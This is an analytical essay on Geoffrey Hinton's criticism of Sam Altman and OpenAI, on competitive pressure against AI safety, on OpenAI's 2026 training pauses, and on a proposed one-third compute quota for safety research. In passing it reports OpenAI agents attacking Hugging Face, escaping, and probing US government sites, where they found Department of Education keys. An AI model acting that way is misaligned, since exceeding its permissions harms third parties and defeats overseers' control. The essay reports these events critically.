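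The new board was hardly neutral. It gave Altman back his seat on the day it announced the findings, and it released only a summary of them. That is a reason to be wary of the judgement that he didn't have to go, but less of a reason to doubt the finding about safety, because the people who fired him say much the same.

Toner, an AI policy expert at Georgetown University, gave her account on a podcast in May 2024 (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She denied that a technical advance had frightened the board. She said Altman had withheld information for years and sometimes lied outright, until the four directors could no longer believe what he told them. They learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had been released. In video testimony at a trial in 2026, Toner said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern that concerned Altman's honesty and "his resistance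 of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

Safety did play a part in the dispute. In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that was more positive about the safety approach of Anthropic, a rival company, than about OpenAI's. She says that Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board, which was already discussing whether to fire him. Sutskever's sworn deposition of 1 October 2025 counts against the view that he acted to defend safety. He said that he had thought publishing the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and that at one point he had supported removing Toner.

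He also said that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman at the request of the independent directors. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent the memo by disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but had waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman.

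One part of the memo alleged that Altman had lied to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, about what another executive, Jason Kwon, thought about the deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release. The allegation concerned GPT-4 Turbo, and Murati was Sutskever's source. If the story is true, it is the best evidence that safety had some part in the firing. But Sutskever never asked Kwon about it. He told the lawyers that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review, and that in hindsight he hadn't known whether Altman was for or against it. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

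The court heard Murati's recorded testimony on 6 May 2026. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she said Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive. Even so, she had wanted him to remain chief executive and feared that the company would fall apart. Sutskever testified on 11 May that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people in every area. This connects Altman's conduct to safety only loosely, because executives who can't trust each other will be bad at most things. Sutskever has interests on both sides, because he runs a competing company, Safe Superintelligence, but also holds a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent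 a year gathering proof* (2026).

The directors fired Altman because they didn't believe him, not because they had judged one of his products to be dangerous. Hinton could fairly reply that he never claimed otherwise, since the reason he gave was his own opinion of Altman. The directors' mistrust also mattered for safety. A nonprofit board can hold a company to its mission only if the chief executive tells it what is going on, and this board learned of the company's main product from Twitter. Sutskever came to regret the firing, but he testified that he backed Altman's return to keep OpenAI from being destroyed, and he confirmed his accusations under oath two and a half years later.

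The trial did not settle who was right about Altman. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018, had sued for $150 billion, alleging that Altman and others had abandoned its nonprofit purpose. On 18 May 2026 the jury took two hours to decide that Musk had filed too late. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, explains that the verdict was only advisory, but the judge agreed and dismissed the claims. The court never ruled on their merits, and even a full judgment might have revealed little about the firing, because the claims concerned OpenAI's conversion into a business.

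### Altman, money and the safety staff

Hinton gave no examples when he said that Altman cared more about profit than safety, but there were several. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who jointly led the team meant to keep superhuman AI under control, resigned and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said that management had not given his team the resources it had promised, including computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team.

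The same month, reporters at Vox revealed that OpenAI had made departing staff promise not to criticise it or lose shares they had earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher, gave up his shares to speak freely. Altman replied that the company had never taken back anyone's shares, that he hadn't known about the clause and that it embarrassed him. People leave companies for many reasons, and Sutskever said he left because he had a new idea that suited a new company. But other leavers may have stayed silent only to keep their shares, so their silence is weak evidence that they had little to complain about.

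More safety leaders left in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) names Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Joshua Achiam, a former head of mission alignment, among them but doesn't give their reasons. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Balesni believes the company fired them because they put safety above its "near-term interests". OpenAI said that they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said the company had objected to the way he communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no further details, so outsiders can't tell which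 side is right.

The change in OpenAI's structure is better evidence, because nobody disputes that it happened. In 2023 the nonprofit board had sole control of the business and could dismiss its chief executive without asking investors. The restructuring ended that sole control. By May 2026 investors valued the company at $852 billion, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Hetzner asked OpenAI to comment on Hinton's remark, and his article records no reply. The closest Altman came to answering was in court on 12 May 2026. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, he argued that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop AI that is both safe and powerful. The argument has some merit, because researchers can't study how the most powerful models behave until somebody builds them, and building them costs more than charities usually raise.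 But it only explains why OpenAI needed money. It doesn't address Leike's complaint, which was about how the company divided its resources once it had them.

Hinton can't observe whether Altman cares more about profit than safety. The evidence from before October 2024 supports the more modest claim that safety research lost out when it competed with products for resources at OpenAI, at least according to a man who was running that research.

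### Why a careful company loses ground

In the banquet speech Hinton said "we now have evidence" that companies chasing short-term profit will not make safety their top priority. He didn't say what the evidence was, but he probably had OpenAI in mind. One company's bad behavior would prove little about other companies, so his claim needs a reason why they would act the same way.

Competition supplies one. Suppose two companies share a market worth 100, and each must decide whether to spend an extra six months on safety or to rush. If they make the same choice, each gets 50. If only one rushes, it gets 80 and the careful one gets 20. Suppose too that each company that rushes adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, and that a disaster would cost each company 100. The expected results are then:

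| | The other company waits | The other company rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **This company waits** | 50 | 15 |
| **This company rushes** | 75 | 40 |

Each company does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and get 40 each, although they would have got 50 each if both had waited. The larger problem is that the table leaves out the harm to everyone else. A company that rushes keeps the extra sales, while most of the damage from a disaster would fall on other people.

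The people in this example don't have to be greedy. An executive who cares a great deal about safety may still decide to stay ahead rather than let someone more careless take the lead. Anthropic makes a similar argument about China, which Hinton doubts. "Short-term profits" therefore doesn't quite describe the pressure. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's AI company were all heading for share sales, and by waiting they risked losing investors, customers and staff as much as that year's profit. A government laboratory racing another country would face much the same incentives.

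Toner and McCauley reached Hinton's conclusion from experience. In an article for The Economist in May 2024, which Hetzner quotes, they wrote that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They were not impartial, having lost their seats on the board, but the events of 2023 partly support their claim. OpenAI's board had no duty to make money and full power to dismiss the chief executive. When it used that power, the staff threatened to walk out and Microsoft, a major investor, offered to take them in. The board gave way within days, so the safeguard failed the first time anyone relied on it, though many of the staff may simply have liked Altman or disliked a board that wouldn't explain itself.

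### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the best evidence against Hinton's premise that profit comes before safety. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company stopped the research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, then restored them one by one. In August it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. One reason was that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the level of hacking ability the company classes as critical.

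OpenAI wrote that these measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring needs about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the run. OpenAI also acted alone, giving up time while its main competitor, Anthropic, carried on. Days earlier, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Toner, who has no reason to flatter Altman, called OpenAI's pause a positive sign.

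In late September OpenAI announced another pause, hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on American government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that agents had found developer keys for Department of Education data and, in another case, had reposted public information from the financial regulator elsewhere online. The company said it would resume only once it was confident of additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company later said it had paused evaluation of its most capable models as well as training.

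OpenAI has also proposed a more systematic way to make such decisions. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run at the frontier. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system's risks are acceptable, like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star", so it doesn't claim to have them yet. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how OpenAI let in outside assessors in November, including METR and Transluce. Transluce had publicly reported that agents apparently from OpenAI tried to hack the Department of Education, so its inclusion suggests that OpenAI cares about more than its image.

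So the premise is false if it means a company under commercial pressure will never give anything up for safety. But both pauses followed embarrassing incidents, while lawmakers were pressing the companies to slow down. The pause announced in August lasted only two weeks, and both times OpenAI kept the decision to resume for itself. Axios observed in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI's effort was legitimate, but added that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause.

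All this fits the example of the two companies, in which rushing gains a company 30 in sales and costs it 5 in expected damage. Rushing stops being profitable once the expected damage to the company itself exceeds 30. An attack on another firm's servers, with the loss of staff and reputation that follows, raises the expected damage. Companies will then spend heavily on preventing the kinds of harm that have already hurt them. But a company that causes a loss of control on the scale Hinton fears will get no such warning unless smaller failures come first. Smaller failures did come in 2026, and OpenAI responded to them, which is more than Hinton's premise would lead one to expect.

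The company leaders' support for a slowdown is weaker evidence than the pauses. Condon reports that by September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both called for one. According to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman backed independent auditors and shared standards that month, but said that pacing AI does not mean stopping. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and prove their safeguards before passing each one. They argued that a company that holds back on its own can lose ground to its competitors. Altman, whom Hinton had accused, was thus describing the mechanism behind Hinton's premise.

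Both companies in the example would vote for a rule that made them both wait, because each would get 50 instead of 40. A company can want such a rule and still rush until it exists. Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be or what would count as passing it. They would also need a government to enforce the limit, because otherwise it would be another promise that each company has a financial reason to break. In September, President Donald Trump agreed with China's leader, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, but he then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China.

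## The call to give a third of computing power to safety research

If every company has a reason to break a voluntary promise, a government has to decide what to require of them all. Hinton's most specific proposal is that AI companies should give safety research a third of the computing capacity they use to train, run and study AI systems. He arrived at that figure in stages, and his earlier proposals were rather different.

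### How the demand grew

In a telephone interview with Nobel Prize Outreach on the morning of the award, Hinton said everybody knows that the remedy for climate change is to stop burning carbon, but that he had no such recipe for AI. He wanted governments to make the large AI companies put "a lot more of their resources" into safety research, so that a firm like OpenAI couldn't neglect it. He gave no figure, and "resources" could mean money, staff or chips.

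At the Toronto press conference later that day, Hinton said that many of the best young researchers should work on AI safety and that governments should force large companies to provide the computing facilities those researchers need, according to remarks the University of Toronto published. He didn't specify a share of computing power this time, and the access he called for could also help researchers who don't work for the companies.

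The one-third figure appeared in December. According to Asia Business Daily's *'AI Daebu' Hinton*, Hinton told the Japanese newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun that companies devoted about 1% of their capacity to safety research, that investment should rise thirtyfold, and that the law should make them allocate one-third of their computing power to it. This is the strictest version of his proposal, but it reached English readers through a Japanese and a Korean newspaper, and the article gives no source for the 1%. In his banquet speech a week later, Hinton asked for research without naming an amount. In April 2025 he was again less strict, suggesting "like a third" in CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, which doesn't mention a law requiring it.

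In October 2023, a year before the prize, Hinton and 24 co-authors released "Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress", which the journal Science published the next year under a new title. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) called on big technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The proposal covered more than computing power, since research budgets also pay for salaries, and the research it listed included reducing bias and defending against influence operations. John Hopfield was not a co-author, and his warning on the day of the award was about understanding AI, not about computing power.

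Bengio and colleagues described a third as comparable to what companies spend on making AI more capable, but neither they nor Hinton derived the figure. ptd (2026) later tried to derive one in a post on the forum LessWrong, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, and settled on a quarter because safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of the capital cost of a nuclear plant. But nuclear engineers spend that money on protection against hazards they understand, whereas Hinton wants research because nobody understands the hazard from AI. "A third" is best read as a round number meaning "about as much as you spend on the rest of your research".

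### Why safety research needs chips

Most experiments on a neural network involve running or training it, which takes computing power. A researcher who suspects that a training method makes models deceptive has to train copies with and without it, then question each one thousands of times. Since a small model may behave differently from a large one, the result is of limited use until someone repeats the work at full size. *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal from the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, says that some safety methods, such as monitoring, also use computing power once a system is running.

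Leike's former team at OpenAI, Superalignment, which he led with Sutskever, used its computing power for experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising a machine more intelligent than they are. It published them in December 2023. According to a source in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a lack of compute held up the team's more ambitious ideas.

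### What would count

Hinton never said which computing power should count toward the total. Companies serve some of their models through cloud partners such as Amazon and Microsoft, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* points out that the developer may be unable to move the chips used for this to research. Anthropic pays for that capacity, but OpenAI did not before 2026, so a rule based on what companies pay for would have treated the two differently. It would be fairer to count only the chips a company is free to reassign.

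Which uses of compute are counted matters even more. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 roughly evenly between research and serving users. For a company like that, a third of all compute would equal two-thirds of what it now uses for research, while a third of research compute would be a sixth of the total. A rule that covered only the final training runs of finished models would require even less, because Epoch AI found that such runs are a small part of research spending at the three companies it compared. Hinton referred to the companies' computing power without qualification, so the plain reading is that he meant a third of all of it.

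Giving a third of computing power to safety research requires deciding which work qualifies. A natural test is whether people do the work mainly to keep AI from causing serious harm. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a stricter test based on effects, under which any work that makes models more capable counts as capabilities work, even if it also makes them safer. They admit that the definition has many edge cases.

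Training from human feedback is one of the hardest kinds of work to classify. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. This teaches the model to refuse to help build a bomb, but also to follow instructions and be pleasant, which is much of what customers pay for. A company could claim nearly all of this training as safety work under the purpose test, but none of it under Dean and Larsen's. The training run for a product shouldn't count, since the company would do it anyway. A study of why such training produces models that flatter their raters surely should. But a fix for flattery also makes a better product, so Dean and Larsen's test, though harder to cheat, might exclude some of the most useful research, including that study.

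Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports on the checks that OpenAI introduced after its agents escaped. If a company monitored everything it did with that 20% overhead, monitoring would take a sixth of its total compute, or half of Hinton's third. Such monitoring may well prevent harm, but it is protection rather than research, and a company could do a great deal of it without learning how to build a safer model. Dean and Larsen sensibly put systems that monitor for misuse in a separate category.

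### What a third would cost

If Hinton's 1% figure is right, a hypothetical company with 90,000 chips would use 900 for safety research and 89,100 for everything else. Under the quota, safety research would get 30,000 chips and everything else would drop to 60,000, a cut of about a third.

The company is also growing. If its capacity triples every year, other work has 60,000 × 3^t chips after t years and regains its old level when 3^t = 1.485, which takes 0.36 years, or a little over four months. Tripling is a reasonable assumption, since Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the growth of OpenAI's compute spending at about three times a year and Anthropic's at four. Other work would also have grown without the quota, so it stays about four months behind where it would have been for as long as the quota and the growth continue.

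This assumes that everyone shares the cut. If the company instead reserves half of its chips for customers, roughly as OpenAI did in 2025, capabilities research falls from 44,100 chips to 15,000 and takes almost a year to recover.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) uses a mathematical model of a company in the last 18 months before AI surpasses top human experts to ask whether chips for safety research should come from customers or from capabilities research. Taking chips from customers reduces the services they receive now. Taking chips from capabilities research delays better models, and also delays the day when that research ends and its chips become free for customers. Gan finds that taking them from research does less harm if research already uses more than about 64% of compute. One leading company's accounts for 2026 show that at least 73% of its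 compute spending is for purposes other than serving paying customers.

Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 75% chance of catastrophe if AI development continues at full speed, and finds that early safety work paid for by customers lowers it to 51%. These numbers don't show that a quota works, because Gan assumes that safety compute produces safety knowledge and that this knowledge reduces the danger. The result about timing is more robust, since anything learned early reduces the danger throughout the period that follows.

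### Promises and disclosures

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn's half-dozen anonymous sources said the team never got close to that amount. Senior staff routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Most of the sources said the shortage grew worse after the failed attempt to remove Altman, but one said it had existed from the start. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Tech Brew, summarising a 2026 New Yorker investigation, puts the team's actual share at about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

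The promise was also badly drafted. Nobody told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI could have said it was still on schedule when it closed the team. And 20% of the compute secured by a given date is a fixed amount, so its share of the total falls as OpenAI adds more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about seventeenfold over 2024 and 2025, so 20% of what it had at the start was little more than 1% of what it had at the end.

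CBS News asked the AI companies in its April 2025 story how much of their computing power went to safety research. None gave a number, though all said safety was important.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that safety work had used 6% of its AI research compute from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If research takes between half and three-quarters of Anthropic's compute, that is between 3% and 4.5% of the total, which is several times Hinton's 1% but well below a third. The estimate is the company's own and covers a single week, although Anthropic promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that outside evaluators will monitor such figures.

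Outsiders have little other evidence. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* estimates the share from the titles of the companies' publications, but it counts each paper equally, regardless of how much computing power the research used. Companies also have good reason to publish their safety work and keep their other research secret.

No government appears to have set a minimum share of compute for safety research. The AI Futures Project wants the United States to require companies to devote 25% of their compute to it, starting at perhaps 5%, and 70% to serving customers. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that companies should first report how they use their compute and let auditors check the reports. This seems right, because a regulator can't enforce a share that nobody has measured. It should also be feasible, since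 Anthropic, quoted in Wheatley (2026), *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

### Would a quota work?

Chips may not be what safety research lacks most. Bengio and colleagues themselves wrote that more computing power for bigger models won't solve the safety problems they described, and that some may need breakthroughs. The Superalignment team had about 25 people at the end. With the 900 chips in the example, a team that size would have 36 per person. The quota would give it 1,200 per person, and it is hard to believe that the team would use all of them well in the first year.

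Still, a shortage of chips kept that team at OpenAI from testing some of its ideas. The Toronto version of Hinton's demand also answers part of the objection, because it includes people as well as machines. The AI Futures Project would let companies meet their minimum by donating compute to outside safety organisations. AI can also increasingly do some of the research, so chips can supply labour, though people then have to trust AI to study whether AI can be trusted. All this favours raising the share over a few years rather than thirtyfold at once.

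Relabelling is a more serious difficulty. A company that must spend a third of its computing power on safety will relabel much of its existing work as safety research, and a regulator knows far less about that work than the company does. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish whatever they do with their safety compute. A company that used it to improve its products would then bear the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But researchers would avoid experimenting on the company's most advanced methods, which most need study, because publication would give them away. The project would allow some exceptions, which auditors would have to police.

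Dean and Larsen propose that each company describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from those it lists as supposedly harmless, and they think thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If they mean 6% of all compute, that is accurate enough to check a minimum safety share of a third, but the error is too large to check a minimum of 5%.

Safety research can also speed up AI, as training from human feedback did. The AI Futures Project assumes that spending 25% of compute on safety would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% on them directly. At that rate, the 30,000 safety chips in the example would add as much to capabilities as 6,000 capabilities chips. Other work would then have the equivalent of 66,000 chips, still well below the original 89,100. The quota would therefore still slow capabilities work, though by less, unless the true rate is several times higher.

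Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a different complaint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough, and that companies must also slow the growth of capabilities so that prevention can keep up. The arithmetic supports him, since a company growing this fast would be doing as much other work as before within months of adopting a quota. But a quota doesn't rule out a slowdown, and Hinton now wants both. IFP, a think tank in Washington, would move compute to safety or to new applications only once automated AI research passes a set threshold of risk. Companies wouldn't have to divert any compute if the danger never came, but the plan gives up the early research that matters most in Gan's model.

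Slowing American research could also help foreign rivals. In the interview where he asked for the law, Hinton called AI development "essentially an arms race" and said China was likely to overtake the United States within ten years. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months. It replies that Chinese companies depend heavily on copying American models and methods, so they would slow down too, and would need about a year to catch up even if American companies stopped altogether. That is more reassuring for a delay of four months than for one of almost a year, which is what the example gives when capabilities research bears the whole cut. A government worried about China would rather take the chips from serving customers, but Gan recommends the opposite for a company that already spends most of its compute on research.
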